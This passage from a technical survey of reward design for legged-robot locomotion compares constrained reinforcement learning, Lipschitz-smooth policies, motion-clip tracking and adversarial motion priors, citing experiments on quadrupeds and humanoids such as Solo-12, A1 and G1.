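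The constraints also permit violations. On a robot with 12 joints, a threshold of 0.025 for the average share of joints above their torque limit allows one joint to exceed its limit 30 per cent of the time if the others never do. The real Raibo did much better, averaging 0.002 over about 25 minutes outdoors, but that is still equivalent to one joint exceeding its limit for a total of 36 seconds. Ruling out rare overloads requires a limit enforced outside the training.

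### Cutting off the reward at a violation

IPO needs extra networks and a changed training objective. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method that needs only a few changed lines in PPO. When the robot breaks a limit, the program treats the episode as if it had ended with a probability δ. The simulated robot carries on, but the program multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ:

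δ = maxᵢ pᵢ × min(violation i / largest recent violation i, 1)

The value of pᵢ sets how strict each limit is. It is 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot force, and it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other limits. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step has a return of 99. If it commits the worst recent violation at every step, the return drops to 16 at pᵢ = 0.05 and to 3 at pᵢ = 0.25.

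Dividing each violation by the largest recent one makes training gradually stricter. If the torque limit is 3 newton-metres and the worst recent torque is 9, a torque of 3.6 exceeds the limit by a tenth as much as the worst one does. When the worst torque drops to 4.2, the same 3.6 exceeds the limit by half as much. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because cutting off negative rewards would benefit the robot, as falling does under heavy penalties.

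Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the 12-joint quadruped Solo-12 with more than 60 constraints, counting those for each joint and foot separately. The constraints limit torque, joint speed, acceleration, action rate, contacts, tilt, hip angle and step duration, and the reward is only for following the command. The robot gets no extra reward for a gentler gait within the limits, so a joint may work at 2.9 newton-metres when 1 would be enough. Kim and colleagues avoid this by keeping a torque term in the reward. A limit suits a quantity with a real boundary, such as a joint stop, better than one that should always be as low as possible, such as energy.

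In simulation on flat ground, the policy earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. P3O, another constrained method, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. The researchers used their own version of P3O, which learned only after they turned two of its constraints back into rewards. In a variant where any violation ended the reward completely, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives a reward.

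The tests on the real robot covered four training seeds, with ten attempts per obstacle for each seed. The robot got its terrain map from an external motion-capture system instead of sensing the terrain itself.

| | All limits everywhere | Style limits on flat ground only | Same, with tracking as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 50% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 40% | 42.5% | 85% |
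| Slope | 30% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 24 cm platform | 17.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Time above the torque limit | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The first column shows a general risk of limits, since a limit on tilt can hinder climbing just as a tilt penalty can. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore switch off the limits on tilt, hips and stepping whenever the terrain map is uneven, which is another rule the designer has to supply. The robot in the second column often did not attempt the stairs sideways. When the researchers also made following the command a constraint, not attempting them became a violation. The success rate doubled, but the robot exceeded its torque limit more often.

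### Weights that change during training

A third method keeps the penalties but lets the program set their weights. The standard version uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that follow the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (cost − limit))

The weight λ grows while the robot exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below it, and β sets how fast λ changes. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the energy use of BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. (The paper prints the rule with a minus sign, which would lower the weight when the robot exceeds the limit.) The researchers had first tried nine fixed energy weights with PPO. Low weights saved no energy, high weights made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. With the adjustable weight, energy use settled at the chosen limit during training, and the paper reports that PPO's policy used about 2.3 times as much energy.

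Finding the energy limit still took about four hours of searching, and the limit depends on the commanded speed: 60 joules per 24-second episode at 0.1 m/s and 80 joules at 0.2 m/s. The method replaces the penalties on torque and joint speed, as well as a reward for following reference joint angles. Twelve reward terms remain, including those for foot slip, contact force, body posture and smooth actions.

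Huang and colleagues also tried longer lists of constraints, including the ones Kim and colleagues used, and found that training became less stable with each addition. They suspect that a humanoid has far fewer acceptable ways of moving than a quadruped, so that many limits together leave little room to learn. IPO was sensitive to its settings on this robot. With a barrier coefficient of 1, the robot exceeded the energy limit, and with 10, it stayed within the limit but fell sooner. The single pair of settings that worked for seven robots may therefore not work for others.

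A Lagrange multiplier needs many updates to rise from zero, and the robot breaks the limit in the meantime. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, but *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* covers training on the physical robot, where one fall can end the experiment. Its method, ROGER, recalculates the reward weights at every time step. ROGER divides a cautious estimate of each penalty's current size by that penalty's threshold, then squares the ratio. Δ is the sum of these squared ratios, capped at 1. The task reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share Δ in proportion to their squared ratios.

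Suppose the thresholds for roll and pitch are both 0.2 radians, and the robot's estimated roll is 0.1 and its pitch 0.05. Dividing each angle by its threshold and squaring the result gives 0.25 and 0.06. Subtracting both from 1 gives the speed reward a weight of 0.69. If the roll reaches 0.2, that weight falls to zero and the robot learns only to tilt less.

On a simulated 60 kg Unitree B1, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* reports a final speed of 0.6 m/s with one violation in 50,000 time steps. A carefully chosen fixed penalty gave about 0.3 m/s with three violations in 25,000 steps. The researchers then trained the real robot from scratch five times, for about an hour each. It never fell, and it reached 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes.

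These results cover a much simpler task than the others in this section. The robot only walked forwards, its sideways hip joints were fixed, and a rhythm generator produced its movements. The reward had only two penalties, for roll and pitch, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can balance ten penalties. In a test with PPO on a simulated one-legged hopper, the method cut torque by 57 per cent and tilt by 59 per cent compared with the default weights, but the hopper still fell at times. The theory behind the method assumes that the ideal gait incurs no penalty, which is impossible when torque is penalised.

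Adapting the weights also can't add a missing term to the reward. The B1's reward had no term for slip, and on a whiteboard covered in lubricant the robot learned to slide forwards with its body level.

### Smoothness inside the network

The last method addresses vibration in the policy. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) trace fluctuating actions to networks with a high Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. With a constant of 10, sensor noise of 0.02 can shift a joint target by up to 0.2, compared with up to 0.02 for a constant of 1.

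Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, lower this sensitivity with a term in the training loss. *DAMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid partly from recorded motion, uses the same term:

E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. For a single output drawn from a bell curve with centre μ(s) and a width σ that is the same in every state, the term equals ‖∇μ‖² / σ², where ‖∇μ‖ is the output's sensitivity to the state. As training narrows the curve, the same sensitivity therefore makes the term larger.

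An action-rate penalty is part of the reward, so PPO has to estimate from noisy samples which changes to the network would reduce it. The program can calculate exactly how changing each parameter would affect the gradient penalty. Chen and colleagues say this penalty takes only a few lines of code, and they used it on four humanoids, including the H1. It still needs a weight because the program adds it to the rest of the loss.

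CAPS, a method that Mysore and colleagues published in 2021, penalises the difference between the network's outputs at successive steps, and between its outputs for a state and a slightly altered copy of that state. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) restrict the network directly in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can magnify its input, which builds a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input into the network.

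All of these methods can replace penalties on action rate and perhaps on joint acceleration. They don't prevent slip, tilt, heavy torque or hard landings, because a policy can respond smoothly to its sensors and still land hard. A low Lipschitz constant weakens the policy's response to a real stumble as well as to noise. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) points out that earlier methods typically apply one bound in every direction. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses a second network to adjust the bound from state to state.

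### A comparison on one humanoid

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on a simulated G1, with three training seeds each. The paper's own method, DeCap, builds on CaT. It sets much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs and waist (20 against 600 rad/s² for acceleration) and starts reducing the reward at 70 per cent of a limit, rather than only after a violation.

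| Method | Arm action rate | Leg action rate | Leg acceleration | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-rate penalty | 4.57 | 11.99 | 44.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, plus second difference | 1.72 | 5.92 | 16.8 | 0.30 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.76 | 8.75 | 32.0 | 0.28 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 6.70 | 25.8 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 1.57 | 9.06 | 35.4 | 0.31 |
| DeCap without early warning | 0.83 | 5.99 | 17.1 | – |
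| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 14.1 | 0.30 |

The method in the second row uses only reward penalties, yet it made leg motion smoother than the gradient penalty, CaT or the barrier did, and arm motion about as smooth. Adding the right term to the reward therefore did as much for smoothness as switching to one of these three methods.

DeCap did better still, but mainly in the arms, where the comparison favours it. With CaT, Panchal and colleagues applied the loose leg limits to the whole body, so the arms could accelerate 30 times as hard as DeCap's before breaking a limit. Giving the arms their own limits accounts for most of DeCap's advantage, since DeCap without early warning already halves CaT's arm action rate. An engineer could also give a penalty separate weights for arms and legs, but Panchal and colleagues didn't test this.

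On the real G1, the arm action rate was 0.10 with DeCap and 0.25 with the two-part penalty, while the leg action rate hardly changed (1.03 against 1.04). The legs used 27 per cent less energy with DeCap. With 1.2 kg attached to one hand, the DeCap policy completed every run, whereas an operator had to steady the robot under the baseline.

DeCap removes the penalties on action rate, acceleration, torque and joint speed. Its reward still penalises foot slip, body height, body motion and deviation from the default pose, all with hand-chosen weights. Training is also sensitive to how the early warning is set. When the warning began at 50 per cent of a limit, training collapsed, and a steeper version raised the speed error to 0.38 m/s. Panchal and colleagues set the limits by measuring how an existing policy moved, so an engineer with a new robot would first have to train a policy that walks reasonably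 well, probably with penalties.

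## Replacing style terms with recorded motion

Penalties and limits require the engineer to list what the robot should avoid. A recording of a dog or a person instead gives examples of acceptable movement, including details that are hard to write as a formula, such as how the arms swing on a staircase. Engineers use recordings in two ways. In reference tracking, the robot reproduces a particular clip, and the reward measures how close each pose is to the recorded one. With a motion prior, the robot follows its usual velocity commands, and a trained network scores how much its movement resembles the recordings in general.

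### Fitting the recording to the robot

A dog has different proportions from a quadruped robot and many more joints, so engineers first have to convert the recording, which they call retargeting. Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, did this for Laikago, a quadruped with twelve motorised joints. They paired points on the dog's hips and feet with points on the robot. The program then looked for the joint angles in each frame that minimise

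Σ (distance between paired points)² + Σ w × (default angle − joint angle)²

The first sum puts the robot's hips and feet where the dog's were. The second keeps each joint near a default angle when several solutions would work. Engineers call this kind of search inverse kinematics.

The result depends on settings that someone has to choose for each robot. In *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot*, Klipfel, Sontakke and colleagues used the same method to transfer an animated wolf's motion to the A1. At the wolf's original size, the robot's front knees bent unreasonably during jumps, so they scaled the coordinates by 0.825. For sitting, they had to account for the knees as well as the hips and feet. They also corrected feet that slid or sank into the ground.

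Inverse kinematics matches positions without accounting for forces, so a clip can look right but be physically impossible. If an animal's body rises 0.2 m in a jump, it comes back down 0.40 seconds after take-off. Scaled by 0.825, the jump is 0.165 m high and should last 0.37 seconds, but in the clip it still lasts 0.40 seconds, so the robot would have to hover slightly to match it. Peng and colleagues note that their reference motions were generally not feasible for the robot, so even the best policy may not reach the maximum reward.

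### Tracking one clip

*DeepMimic* made this approach popular in 2018 by training animated characters to reproduce single motion clips in a physics simulator. Training episodes begin at random points in the clip, so a character can practise landing a jump before it has learned to take off. Peng and colleagues used a similar reward to train a controller for a real robot. In the table, Δ is the difference between the robot and the clip.

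| What the reward compares | Weight | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.5 | exp(−5 Σ Δ²) |
| Joint speeds | 0.05 | exp(−0.1 Σ Δ²) |
| Foot positions relative to the body | 0.2 | exp(−40 Σ Δ²) |
| Body position and orientation | 0.15 | exp(−20 Δ² − 10 Δ²) |
| Body velocity and rotation rate | 0.1 | exp(−2 Δ² − 0.2 Δ²) |

The weights add up to 1. If all twelve joints are 0.1 radian off, the joint-angle term drops from 1 to 0.55, and at 0.3 radian it is almost zero. A robot that stands still or slides on its knees therefore loses most of its reward, although no term specifically penalizes either behavior.

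Fine vibration reduces the reward much less. If every joint vibrates by 0.02 radian to either side at 15 cycles per second, the joint-speed term almost disappears, but its weight is only 0.05. The joint-angle term falls by about 2 per cent, so the total reward falls by at most about 0.06. The robot also gains little from vibrating, because the reward requires the feet to lift and swing as they do in the clip. Peng and colleagues nevertheless smoothed the joint targets with a filter before sending them to the motors.

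The Laikago robot learned to trot, pace, spin and hop while turning 90 degrees in the air. It trotted at 1.08 m/s, compared with 0.84 m/s for the manufacturer's fastest gait, and learned to trot backwards at 1.20 m/s from a dog motion clip played in reverse. The hop came from an artist's animation, so the reference motion doesn't have to be recorded from a living animal.

Tracking did not remove the gap between simulator and robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation tended to fall when they paced or spun on the real Laikago. The researchers therefore gave each policy an extra input that summarised the simulator's randomised mass, friction, delay and other properties. The right values for this input are unknown on the real robot, so they searched for the ones that gave the highest return. The search took about 50 trials of 5 to 10 seconds each, or four to eight minutes in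 total.

One clip showed a dance step called the Running Man, in which the legs appear to walk forwards while the body travels backwards. The robot imitating it kept its feet on the ground and shuffled backwards. Peng and colleagues also could not teach the robot large jumps or fast runs, and they judged their policies less stable than the best hand-built controllers.

### Tracking hundreds of hours of motion

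A policy trained to track one trot can't follow a joystick. To do that, it needs clips for every speed and turn, or a program that generates suitable clips on demand. Klipfel and colleagues fed random keyboard commands to such a program to generate 701 ten-second clips, nearly two hours in total, and trained one policy on all of them in simulation. Their reward compares the robot with the clip only by the position and orientation of the body and the positions of the feet. It omits joint angles so that the policy can learn its own way to place the feet. This also makes the policy more tolerant of retargeting errors in the knees and hips.

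With so many clips, the policy can fail to learn the hard ones or forget those it has already learned. The program therefore tested the policy on all the clips every 200 updates. It drew 70 per cent of the following episodes from clips the robot had failed on and 30 per cent from the rest.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, take this much further with the Unitree G1. A behaviour foundation model is a single policy that engineers train on a very broad collection of movement and can then use for many tasks. The collection here has 102 million frames at 50 per second, or about 567 hours of human motion. Before retargeting, they adjust the proportions of each human skeleton to match the robot's, which leaves less mismatch for inverse kinematics to correct.

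Five reward terms measure how closely the motion matches the clip. Four compare the positions, rotations, linear velocities and angular velocities of the body's parts, and each has a weight of 1. The fifth compares pelvis height and has a weight of 0.5. The reward has only three other terms.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Squared change in the policy's outputs | −0.1 |
| Number of joints outside their position limits | −10 |
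| Survival, for every step on which the robot is still up | 1 |

The robot can receive at most 5.5 per step. The action-rate penalty is 0.73 if all 29 outputs change by 0.5 at once, and the penalty for a single joint beyond its limit is 10. The list has no penalty on torque, acceleration, foot slip, body tilt or arm posture. The reward for matching the clips covers several of these indirectly, because a flailing arm is in the wrong place and a leaning body has the wrong rotation. Zeng and colleagues also compare positions in the room instead of relative to the robot's body, so a foot that slides moves away from its recorded position.

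Tracking recorded motion discourages foot slip only indirectly and weakly. The position term is exp(−e²/0.09), where e² is the squared position error averaged over the body's parts, with positions in metres. If every part is 5 cm out of place, the term loses only 3 per cent, so one foot sliding by 5 cm barely changes it. The velocity terms add some discouragement, but a robot with worn soles might still need a slip penalty.

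In simulation, the policy completed 97 to 98 per cent of unfamiliar clips without any tracked part straying more than half a metre from its target position. The average error in absolute position was between 8 and 9 cm, or about 4 cm excluding the robot's drift and heading error. These figures don't measure how hard the motors worked.

The trained policy doesn't need a full-body clip. During training, the program hid parts of the target at random, so the policy also learned to move the robot from targets for only the pelvis, or for the pelvis and hands, and to generate the other movements itself. A tracking policy trained this way can therefore be used for ordinary walking if something converts the velocity command into a path for the pelvis.

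Training on recorded motion can take a lot of computing power. The largest runs used 64 graphics processors with 8,192 simulated robots each and collected 33.6 million samples per update, about 340 times as many as Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal. More recordings did not always help. Zeng and colleagues divided the space of poses and speeds into 2,000 regions and counted how many a dataset covered. Tripling the amount of motion from a single source left coverage at about 94 per cent and barely improved tracking. Adding other sources raised coverage to almost 100 per cent and improved tracking considerably, but only on test clips from new sources.

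### How a motion prior works

A motion prior scores style without comparing the robot to any particular clip. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, introduced the method for animated characters. The method trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator takes two successive body states and outputs a number D, which should be 1 if the pair comes from the recordings and −1 if it comes from the policy.

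The prior's inputs are the body's velocity and rotation rate, the joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. They don't include the command, so the same prior can be used for a robot that walks to a target and for one that follows a joystick.

Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

E_rec[(D − 1)²] + E_pol[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) E_rec[‖∇D‖²]

where E_rec is an average over recorded transitions and E_pol an average over the policy's. The program then converts D into the style reward:

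style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

The total reward is a weighted sum of this number and the task reward.

For each transition, the first two terms of the loss are smallest when D equals (p − q) / (p + q), where p is the transition's frequency in the recordings and q is its frequency in the policy's movement. The table shows the resulting rewards.

| Where the transition occurs | D | Style reward |
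|---|---|---|
| Only in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the policy's movement | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only in the policy's movement | −1 | 0 |

A policy that reproduces the recordings perfectly receives 0.75 per step, because the discriminator cannot distinguish its motion from the recorded motion. A style reward that rises towards 1 during training may mean that the discriminator is learning too slowly to keep up with changes in the policy.

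The reward is zero whenever D is below −1. If the discriminator separates the two kinds of movement too sharply, all early attempts receive rewards close to zero, and a slightly better stride receives hardly more than a bad one. The third term of the loss, the gradient penalty, counteracts this by penalizing steep changes in D around recorded transitions, so that movements close to a recorded one receive similar scores.

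The gradient in this penalty is the change in D per unit of change in the discriminator's input, as *AMP* states explicitly. Escontrela and colleagues use φ for both the network's parameters and the subscript of the gradient, so their formula appears to penalise sensitivity to the parameters. This is probably a notational slip, because they took the training objective from *AMP*. Implementations should take the gradient with respect to the input.

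Both papers set w to 10, which is a strong restriction. A discriminator that outputs 0 for everything has a loss of 2 and a gradient penalty of zero, so a well-trained one must have a total loss of 2 or less. Its average squared slope at recorded transitions is therefore at most 2/5, which means a typical slope of at most 0.63 per unit of input. *AMP* tested the method with each component removed in turn, and removing the gradient penalty harmed the results most. Performance fluctuated widely during training, and the finished movements had visible faults.

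### A dog's gait on the A1

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a motion prior could replace hand-written style terms on a real robot. They retargeted 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. They weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the task reward at 0.35. Training took 16 hours on one GPU and used 4 billion control steps. The table gives the results in simulation.

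| Commanded speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

The vibration disappeared. In this experiment, vibrating had improved the speed term by about 0.06, which adds 0.02 to the total reward at a weight of 0.35. A movement that never occurs in the recordings loses up to 0.49 (0.65 × 0.75) of style reward compared with a perfect imitation, so the robot no longer gains by vibrating.

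The robot was 0.03 to 0.09 m/s too slow, whereas the policy trained on speed alone was never off by more than 0.02 m/s. This can happen because of the weights. If the speed term has a weight of 1 within the task reward, an error of 0.09 m/s reduces the total by only 0.03, which an increase of 0.05 in the style reward offsets. An engineer who needs closer tracking can give the task a larger weight, at the risk of a less dog-like gait. The policy with 13 hand-designed terms had the same average error of 0.06 m/s but went too fast.

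The cost of transport was 21 to 32 per cent lower with recorded dog motion than with the hand-designed terms. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that evolution made the dog's movement efficient and that the robot copied some of that efficiency. On the real A1, the policy paced at 1 m/s and switched to a canter when the commanded speed rose to 2 m/s, much as animals change gait to save energy.

However, the comparison has only one hand-designed baseline, and Escontrela and colleagues don't report tuning it for the A1. It uses the same torque weight that Sabatini and colleagues use for the much heavier ANYmal, and a stronger torque penalty might have removed part of the difference in energy. The experiment is good evidence that a few seconds of recorded motion can replace a long list of style terms, but weaker evidence that the recorded motion works better than a well-tuned list.

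### Data the robot can use

Replacing style terms with recorded motion requires suitable recordings, though the A1 needed very little data and could turn through a winding course and follow speeds that the dog had not shown. A prior also restricts the robot to movements near its data. *AMP* trained a simulated humanoid to move at commanded speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. With a mixture of walking, jogging and running clips, it earned 0.90 of the possible task reward and changed gait as the commanded speed rose. With only walking clips, it earned 0.46 because it never ran, and with only running clips, it could not move slowly enough.

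The same problem can affect commands that are easy for the robot. The German Shepherd clips contain no standing, so a robot that correctly stands still when the commanded speed is zero receives a low style reward. The engineer can add a short clip of standing or switch off the style reward at low commanded speeds.

There are no animal recordings for robots with wheels on their feet, and few recordings for robots with unusual legs. In these cases, engineers can start from the motions of an older controller, as Xie and colleagues did for Cassie. These motions already fit the robot's joints and mass, but they may include the old controller's faults.

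When retargeting produces an impossible pose, such as a frame in which the dog seems to hover, tracking still rewards the robot for matching it at that moment. A motion prior only rewards movement with a similar overall distribution, so the robot can skip the frame. But if many frames are infeasible, the discriminator can always tell the robot's motion from the reference data because those frames are missing, and the style reward stays low under any policy.

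In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) retargeted human clips to the humanoid Kuavo, but the results showed floating feet and a body that tilted too far. For each terrain, they therefore trained a separate policy in simulation with those clips as its motion prior, then recorded the policy's movements. The new recordings follow the simulator's physics and include the shape of the ground under the robot. Each policy took about 12 hours to train.

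### Unstable training and favoured gaits

In ordinary training the reward stays fixed, but a style reward changes because the discriminator is trained alongside the policy. Policies from different runs can therefore receive different style rewards for the same movement, and a falling style reward may only mean that the discriminator has improved. *AMP* reduces this instability partly by training the discriminator on stored older movements as well as the latest ones, so that it doesn't overfit to the latest.

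The method can still settle on a poor solution. When *AMP* trained characters on single clips without any task, one that was meant to learn a front flip instead learned to shuffle forwards and avoid falling. A tracking program can end the episode as soon as the pose departs too far from the clip, so shuffling earns little reward. A motion prior can't apply this test because it doesn't match each pose to a moment in the clip. Tracking was also more accurate on 14 of the 16 clips. For walking, the average position error was 1.8 cm with tracking and 3.0 cm with the motion prior.

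A policy may also use only one of the recorded gaits, even though the style reward should in theory favor the missing ones. Suppose half the recordings show trotting and half pacing, and the robot only trots. Then D is −1/3 for trotting, which earns 0.56, while pacing would earn 1. But the robot gets the higher reward only if random variation produces a pacing stride, and a few accidental pacing steps will probably end in a stumble.

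The learning algorithm matters too. In *Adversarial Priors Unleashed with Soft Actor Critic*, Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner trained a simulated Go2 to walk and trot from dog recordings, with three seeds per method. With PPO, the hind legs lost their rhythm and the feet lifted unevenly. With Soft Actor-Critic, which stores and reuses past experience, the gait was steadier and closer to a dog's. They call the findings preliminary. They measured quality by the average style reward, which is a weak basis for comparing methods because some runs may have trained a more demanding discriminator than others. The visible differences in gait are better evidence. However, Escontrela and colleagues obtained a usable gait with PPO.

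### Natural movement and motor load

The discriminator's inputs do not include torque, contact force or temperature. It would therefore give the same score to two robots that move identically, even if one heats its motors needlessly by pushing its feet against the floor in opposing directions.

A graceful posture may also be a bad one for a particular robot. If a 12 kg robot trots with two feet on the ground at a time, each supporting leg carries about 59 newtons. With the knee 0.1 m in front of the foot, the knee motor has to hold 5.9 newton-metres. Straightening the leg to halve that distance halves the torque and cuts the motor's heat to a quarter. Standing taller helped keep Ségas and colleagues' Go2 from overheating, and a style reward based on a crouching animal would have opposed that change.

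The A1's low cost of transport only partly addresses this concern. It shows that the dog's gait wastes little movement, but it counts only mechanical power and doesn't measure how hot the motors become. A robot that has to work for hours still needs a penalty or a limit on torque or heat, and an engineer can add either one without giving up the motion prior.

### A motion prior with penalties on rough ground

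Guo and colleagues combine the methods in this way. They point out that a fixed motion prior can hinder the robot on difficult terrain, where it must depart from its usual style to stay upright. Their discriminator therefore receives a map of the ground along with the robot's movement. A third network, trained on 29.6 minutes of the second recordings, generates example movements to suit each patch of ground. On a narrow beam, the robot learns from examples with outstretched arms, and on stairs from examples with a lowered body.

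The reward keeps ten penalties, on joint speed, joint acceleration, torque, power, action rate, the second difference of the action, joint limits, foot slip, contact force and falls. Another hand-written penalty applies to bad footholds, where a toe comes too close to the front of a step or part of a sole hangs over an edge. The list is longer than the one Seo and colleagues used without any recordings. The style reward replaces terms for arm posture and gait, while the penalties still protect the hardware.

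The researchers compared T-GMP with a policy that had no motion prior and with one that used an ordinary prior. The table gives the percentage of simulated robots that crossed each terrain.

| Terrain | No motion prior | Ordinary prior | T-GMP | T-GMP without foothold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 93.0 | 93.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Narrow beam | 79.7 | 86.7 | 96.9 | 94.1 |
| High platform | 93.4 | 90.3 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
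| Stairs, up | 86.3 | 89.1 | 96.5 | 95.7 |
| Stairs, down | 85.5 | 82.6 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Slope, up | 92.2 | 93.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Slope, down | 95.3 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

The ordinary prior helped on the beam but did slightly worse than no prior on the platform and when descending stairs, as one would expect if its examples don't suit the ground. On the stairs, almost all of T-GMP's advantage came from the foothold penalty. Without it, T-GMP's success rate was within half a percentage point of that of the policy with no prior.

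The policy without a prior was not a strong baseline for judging style, because its reward had no terms for the upper body. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well good hand-written terms for the arms could work. Producing the recordings also took some hand design, which moved part of the work from the final reward to the data. For terrains such as stairs and beams, Guo and colleagues added constraints on the body's height or on balancing with the arms when they trained the policies that supplied the examples.

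They report that the style reward made training much less sensitive to the other weights and that they could reuse one set with minimal adjustment. They didn't test this by varying the weights, as Jeon and colleagues did with their guiding terms. The claim is plausible for weights that are too low, because the style reward alone is enough to discourage vibration. The style reward offers less protection against weights that are too high, which can still keep the robot from moving.

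On the real 55 kg Kuavo, the policy walked up and down stairs and slopes, climbed a 30 cm platform and crossed a gap and a beam. Guo and colleagues also report that, in simulation, torque and joint acceleration fluctuated less than with the other methods. The reward still included the ten penalties, so these results don't show whether a motion prior could protect the motors without those penalties.

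### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the robot has to do and what recordings are available.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| A particular movement, such as a dance or a turn in the air | Tracking |
| Velocity commands, with recordings that cover the required speeds | Motion prior |
| Many different whole-body tasks, with a large computing budget | Tracking with a broad collection of clips |
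| A body unlike any animal's | Hand-written terms, or recordings of an existing controller |
| A gait that looks good but overheats, slips or lands hard | One more penalty or a limit |

For a quadruped that only has to walk reliably, a short hand-written list of penalties is usually the easier first attempt, and with fast training the engineer can see within a day whether it is enough. Recorded motion is more attractive for humanoids, whose arms and torso need several style terms that conflict with balance, and for robots that should change gait with speed.

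Before training on recordings, the engineer can play the retargeted clips on the simulated robot and compare the joint speeds with the motors' limits. Playback also shows whether feet sink, slide or hover, while these errors are still easy to correct. Listing the commands the robot will receive helps the engineer check that the clips include standing, walking backwards, stepping sideways and turning. If a movement is missing, the engineer can add a clip, play an existing one backwards or weaken the style reward for the commands that need it.

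The weights of the style and task rewards still need tuning. *AMP* used 0.5 for each, while the A1 experiments used a style weight of 0.65 and the Go2 experiments used 0.7. If the robot moves well but too slowly, the task weight is probably too low. If it keeps its speed but vibrates, the style weight may be too low, or the discriminator may have failed to learn.

Penalties on action rate and joint limits are worth keeping with either method, and Zeng and colleagues keep them even with 567 hours of examples. The style reward has no fixed scale, so the finished policy has to pass the same tests of slip, torque and impact as one trained with hand-written terms.
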